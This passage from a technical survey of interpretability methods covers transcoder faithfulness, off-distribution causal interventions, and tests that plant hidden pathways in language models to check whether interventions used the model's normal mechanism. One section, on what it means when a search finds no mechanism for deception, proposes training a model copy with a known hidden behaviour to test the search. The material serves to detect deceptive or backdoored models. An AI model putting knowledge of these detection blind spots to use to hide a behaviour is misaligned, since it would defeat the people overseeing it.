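where the right-hand side is the sum of the squared differences between the entries. Adding this as a penalty removed the memorising feature in the toy model, though some of the other features remained slightly wrong. Olah doesn't expect or want a perfect match in real models, because superposition probably adds many small slopes that don't reflect separate mechanisms. An analyst can also use the left-hand side as a test of a finished transcoder. The choice of $v$ matters here too. If $v$ has the identity covariance in a whitened space, the test gives more weight to directions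 with high variance in the original space.

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which gives the approximation more freedom. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with one of these transcoders to draw graphs of how features lead to an answer. Barez and colleagues note that the resulting model has the same top prediction as the original on only about 50% of prompts. For a single prompt, researchers can make the match exact by holding the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed and adding each layer's remaining error. Because these corrections guarantee the match, it isn't evidence that the graph is right.

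*Cross-Layer Transcoders are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder that skips a step in the original model's computation. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute "exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true, and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true". The first layer checks each pair, and the second combines the results. The transcoder reproduced all 16 cases perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. Transcoders that could each write to only one layer kept both steps.

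The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. In one common version, the penalty depends on the length of a feature's concatenated output vectors. The penalty is then $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ for one feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, and 2 for two features that each write one such vector.

The analyst can expose the shortcut by intervening between the layers of the original network. Suppose both pairs pass the check. Each adds 1 to the second layer's input sum, and that layer outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(1+1-1)=1$. Deleting one of the intermediate results changes the output to $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-1)=0$. If the original network computed the answer directly from the inputs, as the transcoder does, deleting an intermediate result would not change the output.

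The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in all layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. Both results fit the shortcut explanation, but nobody knows the true mechanism in these models. One reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers replied that two mechanisms can produce the same output for every input but compute it differently, as different methods of multiplication do.

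### What a missing mechanism means

Suppose an analyst searches a stand-in for the original model and finds no mechanism that produces deception. Barez and colleagues warn that the original model may still have one, because the two may compute the same output differently. The search may also have covered only part of the stand-in. They recommend stating exactly what was searched, for example by reporting that no such mechanism appeared among the 10% of nodes and connections with the highest scores.

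Finding nothing in the stand-in is more informative if the stand-in behaves like the original on the prompts being studied. If the original gives a deceptive answer and the stand-in doesn't, the relevant computation may lie in the reconstruction error, in which case searching the stand-in's features won't find it. The analyst can also test the search itself by training a copy of the model to have a known hidden behaviour, building a stand-in for it in the same way, and checking whether the search finds the mechanism. If it doesn't, finding nothing in the real case is almost no evidence that the model lacks such a mechanism.

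A mechanism found in the stand-in is a hypothesis about the original model. Barez and colleagues suggest testing it with interchange interventions, treating the stand-in as the proposed algorithm. The analyst swaps a feature's value between two inputs in the stand-in, makes the corresponding change in the original and compares the outputs. Agreement supports the mechanism only if the change to the original acts through the route the model normally uses, because a change can also produce the right output through a hidden pathway.

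## Testing whether an intervention used the model's normal mechanism

When an analyst edits an activation in transformed coordinates and maps it back, they may get an activation that no input would produce. The later layers may then reach the predicted output through units that ordinary inputs leave inactive. The dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described are one example.

### How edits leave the natural distribution

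Suppose a class's activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Copying the first coordinate of $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape that avoids this problem is a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

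Whether swapping a coordinate between two activations produces a natural activation depends on the choice of coordinates. If two neurons always hold equal values, swapping one of them between $(1,1)$ and $(3,3)$ gives $(3,1)$, which never occurs naturally. If the space is first rotated so that one axis lies along the diagonal, the data vary in only one coordinate, and swapping that coordinate gives another natural activation. For Gaussian data, whitening by principal components ensures that swaps produce natural activations, because the new coordinates are independent. Real activations aren't Gaussian, so whitening doesn't guarantee this for them.

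Grant and colleagues compared natural activations with activations edited by three methods: adding a difference between averages and splicing in SAE reconstructions, both in Llama 3 8B Instruct, and Boundless DAS in a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama. They measured the earth mover's distance, the average distance that the points in one cloud must travel to form the other. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from a natural sample than a second natural sample was. They stress that this alone doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

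Even copying a component's entire value from another prompt creates an unfamiliar combination, because the rest of the model is still processing the original prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect then includes an interaction between the component and the rest of the model. Suppose the output is the product of a component and one other signal, both 1 on a clean prompt and 0 on a corrupted one. Setting the component to 0 in the clean run lowers the output from 1 to 0, but setting it to 1 in the corrupted run leaves the output at 0 because the other signal is still 0.

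The interaction is provably small when the two prompts produce similar activations or when the later layers are close to linear. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, swapping activations in either direction ranked GPT-2's attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. The prompts were less similar in a task that required completing a sentence with the right name, and the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Closely matched prompts therefore make a swap easier to interpret.

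This mismatch can also distort comparisons between explanations. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits, which are sets of components proposed as the mechanism for a task. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well received the better intervention-based score. They chose 100 of these errors for closer study, and restoring selected signals from the unedited model reversed 96 of them.

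### Harmless and harmful divergence

Some unnatural activations do no harm. Let $\psi$ be the computation that follows the edit. A change $v$ lies in what Grant and colleagues call the behavioural null space if

$$\psi(x+v) = \psi(x)$$

for every natural activation $x$ under consideration. The later layers might also respond only to a coordinate's sign. If that coordinate is 1 on short texts and 3 on long ones, putting a 1 into a long text's activation creates a new combination but leaves the output unchanged.

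Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. A change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter an intermediate layer, so it could undermine a claim about that layer but not one about the output.

To show a harmful case, Grant and colleagues built a small network with four inputs and three units:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),$$

$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

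The network outputs "class A" if the units sum to more than zero, and "class B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The edit adds the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to each class B activation.

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: $(1,0,1,0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: $(0,1,1,0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: $(0,0,1,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
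| Class B: $(0,0,1,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the edit: $(0.5,0.5,1,-0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the edit: $(0.5,0.5,1,0.5)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to A. The first does so through $u_3$, which no natural activation switches on, so it doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A. The second does so through $u_1$, which takes the same value as for a natural A. Yet both edited activations are 0.87 from the nearest natural one, so that distance doesn't distinguish the two edits.

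Grant and colleagues suggest two safeguards. One is to check which ReLU units the edit switches on, which separates the two cases. The other is to project the edited activation onto the region between class A's natural activations and check whether the effect remains. In this network, both edits project to $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$, the average of the two kinds of A, which has a sum of 0. The network doesn't classify this average as A, so the projection test rejects both edits, including the one that used an ordinary unit.

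### Changes that appear only in other contexts

An edit can also work in the contexts tested but have a different effect elsewhere. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a class C and a context signal $c$. The scores become

$$A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad B = 0.25, \qquad C = u_3 + c - 1,$$

and the highest score wins, with ties between A and B going to A.

After the first edit, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores $c - 0.5$. The network gives the intended answer, A, when $c$ is below 0.75 and answers C when it is higher. On natural activations $u_3$ is 0, so C can win only when $c$ exceeds 1.25. An analyst who tested the edit only at $c=0.5$ would see the predicted answer and miss that the edit had also lowered the threshold for answering C.

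Nobody can test every context. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the null space and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

### Training interventions to stay closer to natural activations

Their proposed remedy gives DAS a second objective. Suppose a swap should leave the activation with particular values for each of the hypothesised variables. The researcher finds natural activations with those values and averages them to get a target, $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$, called a counterfactual latent vector. Training then minimises

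$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DAS}} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac12\lVert \hat h - h_{\mathrm{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{\mathrm{CL}})\right),$$

where $\hat h$ is the edited activation and $\epsilon$ sets the weight of the new term. In the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of $\epsilon$ brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without reducing IIA.

Grant and colleagues also tried applying the loss only to the subspaces assigned to the variables. They tested this on synthetic activations with ten classes, two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise. Training with this loss alone, instead of the usual DAS objective, reduced the earth mover's distance along the two features from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting maps also worked better on classes held out from fitting. Across 30 fits, the divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation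 in IIA on held-out classes.

This is promising, but the improvement on new classes comes from synthetic data. Grant and colleagues also warn that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. The average can be a poor target too, since class A's average in the small network isn't classified as A.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng et al., 2026) trains a diffusion model, a type of model often used to generate images, on natural activations and uses it to move steered activations back toward natural ones. Like the DAS objective, this controls the activation only where the edit is made.

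### Planting hidden pathways in real models

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions used the wrong mechanism, so there are no labeled examples for testing a detector. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created labeled examples by adding hidden pathways to four models: GPT-2 small (124M parameters), Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

They used two tasks. One was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The keys near the cabinet". The other was choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Two or four layers after the edited one, they planted 24 units of the form

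$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top \tilde x - b),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the input to that layer's MLP and $u$ is a chosen direction. They set $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u^\top\tilde x$ on any benchmark prompt. The units are therefore silent on every benchmark prompt, and the model behaves as before until an intervention pushes an activation past the threshold.

The pathways came in four types:

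- new units that affect the output directly
- extra input to one existing neuron
- extra input spread over 64 existing neurons
- extra input spread over 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range.

With the first three types, at least one unit can show unusual activity. With the last, only the combination of values is unusual.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, which varied the model, task, edit location, pathway and random seed. The interventions included full swaps, differences between averages and several forms of DAS. They compared each intervention's output with the planted pathways on and off. If the intervention gave the intended answer but the answer flipped when the pathways were off, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success.

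### Distance at the edited site

They then tested whether various scores could identify the wrong-mechanism successes. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC below the chance level of 0.5 means the score tends to rank genuine successes above wrong-mechanism ones.

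On the pronoun task, AUROC was only 0.21 to 0.46 for two common distance measures, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations. Successes that used planted pathways were therefore usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, whereas a genuine success often requires a larger change to the activation.

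Distance from the fitted surface was more useful for identifying interventions in which the pathways supplied most of the decision, with scores of 0.53 to 0.84 across all interventions, including failures. This advantage disappeared among successful interventions, which are the ones analysts mainly draw conclusions from.

These results cast doubt on some current checks. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that edited activations in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and lengths within 10%, well within the natural variation. The edits had their effect at one particular position, even though they moved activations about as far at other positions. This is good evidence against general disruption of the model, but it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

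*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags edits whose Mahalanobis distance (the distance from the mean after whitening) exceeds a threshold, which is 2 by default. For natural activations, the average squared distance equals the number of dimensions, so a typical activation in 768 dimensions has a distance of about 28. The check would therefore flag nearly every natural activation unless the analyst rescales the distance or raises the threshold.

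### Clamping later units to their normal range

Liu and Chen propose testing the later layers instead. For each later MLP neuron, they record the range of values it takes on natural prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention while holding every neuron within its range, one layer after another. If $m$ is the difference between the two answers' logits, their score, called hidden-pathway contribution (HPC), is

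$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(m)\,(m - m_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |m|}.$$

For example, suppose an edit gives "she" a lead of 3, clamping changes this to a lead of 1 for "he", and the typical natural lead is 4. The score is $(3 + 1)/4 = 1$, which means clamping shifted the lead away from "she" by as much as a typical natural lead.

Clamping would distinguish the two edits in the small network. For natural class A activations, $u_3$ is always 0, so clamping it removes the first edit's effect. The second edit leaves $u_1$ at 0.25, which is within its range, so clamping $u_1$ has no effect.

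In the table, Algorithm 1 is Grant and colleagues' test for harmful divergence. It adds the unnatural part of an edit to other natural activations and measures how much the output changes. The ranges cover both tasks and all four models.

| Score | Visible in single units | Every unit within range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
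| Algorithm 1 | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping clearly worked best when single units showed the pathway. Part of this success came from the test's design, because setting a planted silent unit to zero is almost the same operation Liu and Chen used to label the interventions. The results for pathways through existing neurons are more informative.

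Clamping was unreliable when every unit stayed within its range. Suppose two neurons each vary between −1 and 1 but always have opposite signs on natural inputs. An edit that sets both to 1 creates an unnatural combination, but clamping each neuron to its own range changes nothing. To catch such combinations, Liu and Chen first projected each later layer's activation onto the main directions of variation among its 30 nearest natural neighbours. This raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen. On the pronoun task, the AUROC was only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen.

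The exact scores also deserve some caution because they changed with the averaging method and the hardware. The table averages over configurations, but when Liu and Chen pooled the interventions instead, clamping's AUROC for visible pathways on GPT-2's pronoun task fell from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77. Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76 and reduced the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

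### What DAS found when a shortcut existed

Liu and Chen also fitted DAS to the models with planted pathways. On the pronoun task, pathways visible in single units supplied more than half of the decision in 81–100% of DAS's successes. Pathways that kept every unit within range did so in only 6–25%. DAS searches for any direction that produces the intended output, so it will use a hidden pathway if that is easier than using the model's own mechanism.

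On subject–verb agreement, the share for visible pathways was at most 7% in GPT-2, but 17–26% in Pythia-1.4B, 46–47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47–76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen attribute GPT-2's low share to a strong natural signal for this task.

Fitting DAS to the unmodified model did not prevent the problem. When such a direction was applied with the pathways present and each swap was scaled by a factor between 0.2 and 4, visible pathways dominated 31–77% of the successes on the pronoun task. Analysts should therefore keep swaps at their natural size, or at least report results at that size separately.

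They also tested restricted DAS, which can't use the direction found in the unmodified model or the leading principal components at the edited site. If those directions contain the genuine signal, any success has to come from elsewhere. With 32 components excluded, restricted DAS still changed 12–26% of GPT-2's pronoun answers through visible pathways, and the pathways dominated every success. An analyst who saw only the success rate might have concluded that the model stores gender in a second place.

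In GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty to DAS for moving later activations away from natural ones. On the pronoun task, this reduced the share of successes dominated by visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But for restricted DAS, these pathways still dominated 92–100% of the remaining successes. The penalty can steer DAS toward the normal mechanism only if the restrictions allow DAS to use that mechanism.

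### The same test in unmodified models

Liu and Chen planted the pathways, chose how many to include, and made them strong. The 81–100% therefore describes what happens when such shortcuts exist, and does not estimate how often training creates them or how often DAS misleads analysts in ordinary models.

They looked for natural cases by applying the clamping test to models without planted pathways and counting the successes that scored above 1. For full swaps, differences between averages, and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes scored above 1 in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none did in Qwen. Restricted DAS in Pythia-6.9B succeeded on 24–33% of examples when they excluded only one principal component, but none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. This is probably because the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

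Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one or four components excluded, about 30% of restricted DAS successes on subject–verb agreement scored above 1 (49 of 154 and 47 of 155, respectively). On the pronoun task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from edits at the final token, where no successful full swap scored above 1. The edits were also 2.5 to 7 times as far from the fitted surface of natural activations as full swaps at the same place.

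Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because there is no ground truth to check them against in an unmodified model. Later layers may react to the clamping itself, which could exaggerate the loss. Liu and Chen also measured the natural ranges on the same templated prompts that they edited. A neuron pushed outside its range on those prompts might regularly reach the same values in other text, and the edit would then have used a mechanism that the model does have. Measuring the ranges on more varied text would help show whether this is the case.

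The near-zero results in the other models are also limited evidence. In models with planted pathways, a score above 1 identified 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway was visible in single units, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed within range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a pathway through attention or at another position. The results are good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks rarely depend on single neurons outside their normal range, but they provide little evidence about unusual combinations of neurons.

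### Predicting what the next step does with the edit

An analyst can also test whether a later step uses the edited value as the hypothesis predicts. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the model's internal representation of this bit but not the written text. If the model used the bit as part of the state, it should apply the next move to the edited value.

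The edit had the intended effect in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random directions. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, which wouldn't happen if the edit merely pushed the model toward one answer.

Steering vectors in ordinary models gave a different result. Shih and colleagues gave Qwen and Llama models prompts with mismatched examples, then added a vector that made Qwen put verbs into the past tense or Llama translate English into Spanish. For comparison, they replaced the final token's activation with the one from a correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one. The steering vector had 54% of the replacement's effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. But it was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the mismatched and correct prompts' activations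 in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. At that typical length, the vectors had less than 2% of the replacement's effect.

Replacing the activation at only the chosen layer also achieved less than 2%. The vectors therefore don't work by recreating the activation the model would normally have there. These replacements don't test whether the model still builds its usual representation of the task in later layers or at other tokens.

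Changing the next step is most useful as a test when the same edited value should produce different outputs depending on that step. It is less useful for a value like the carry in addition, which should always add 10, because a direction that just raises the answer by 10 would also pass.
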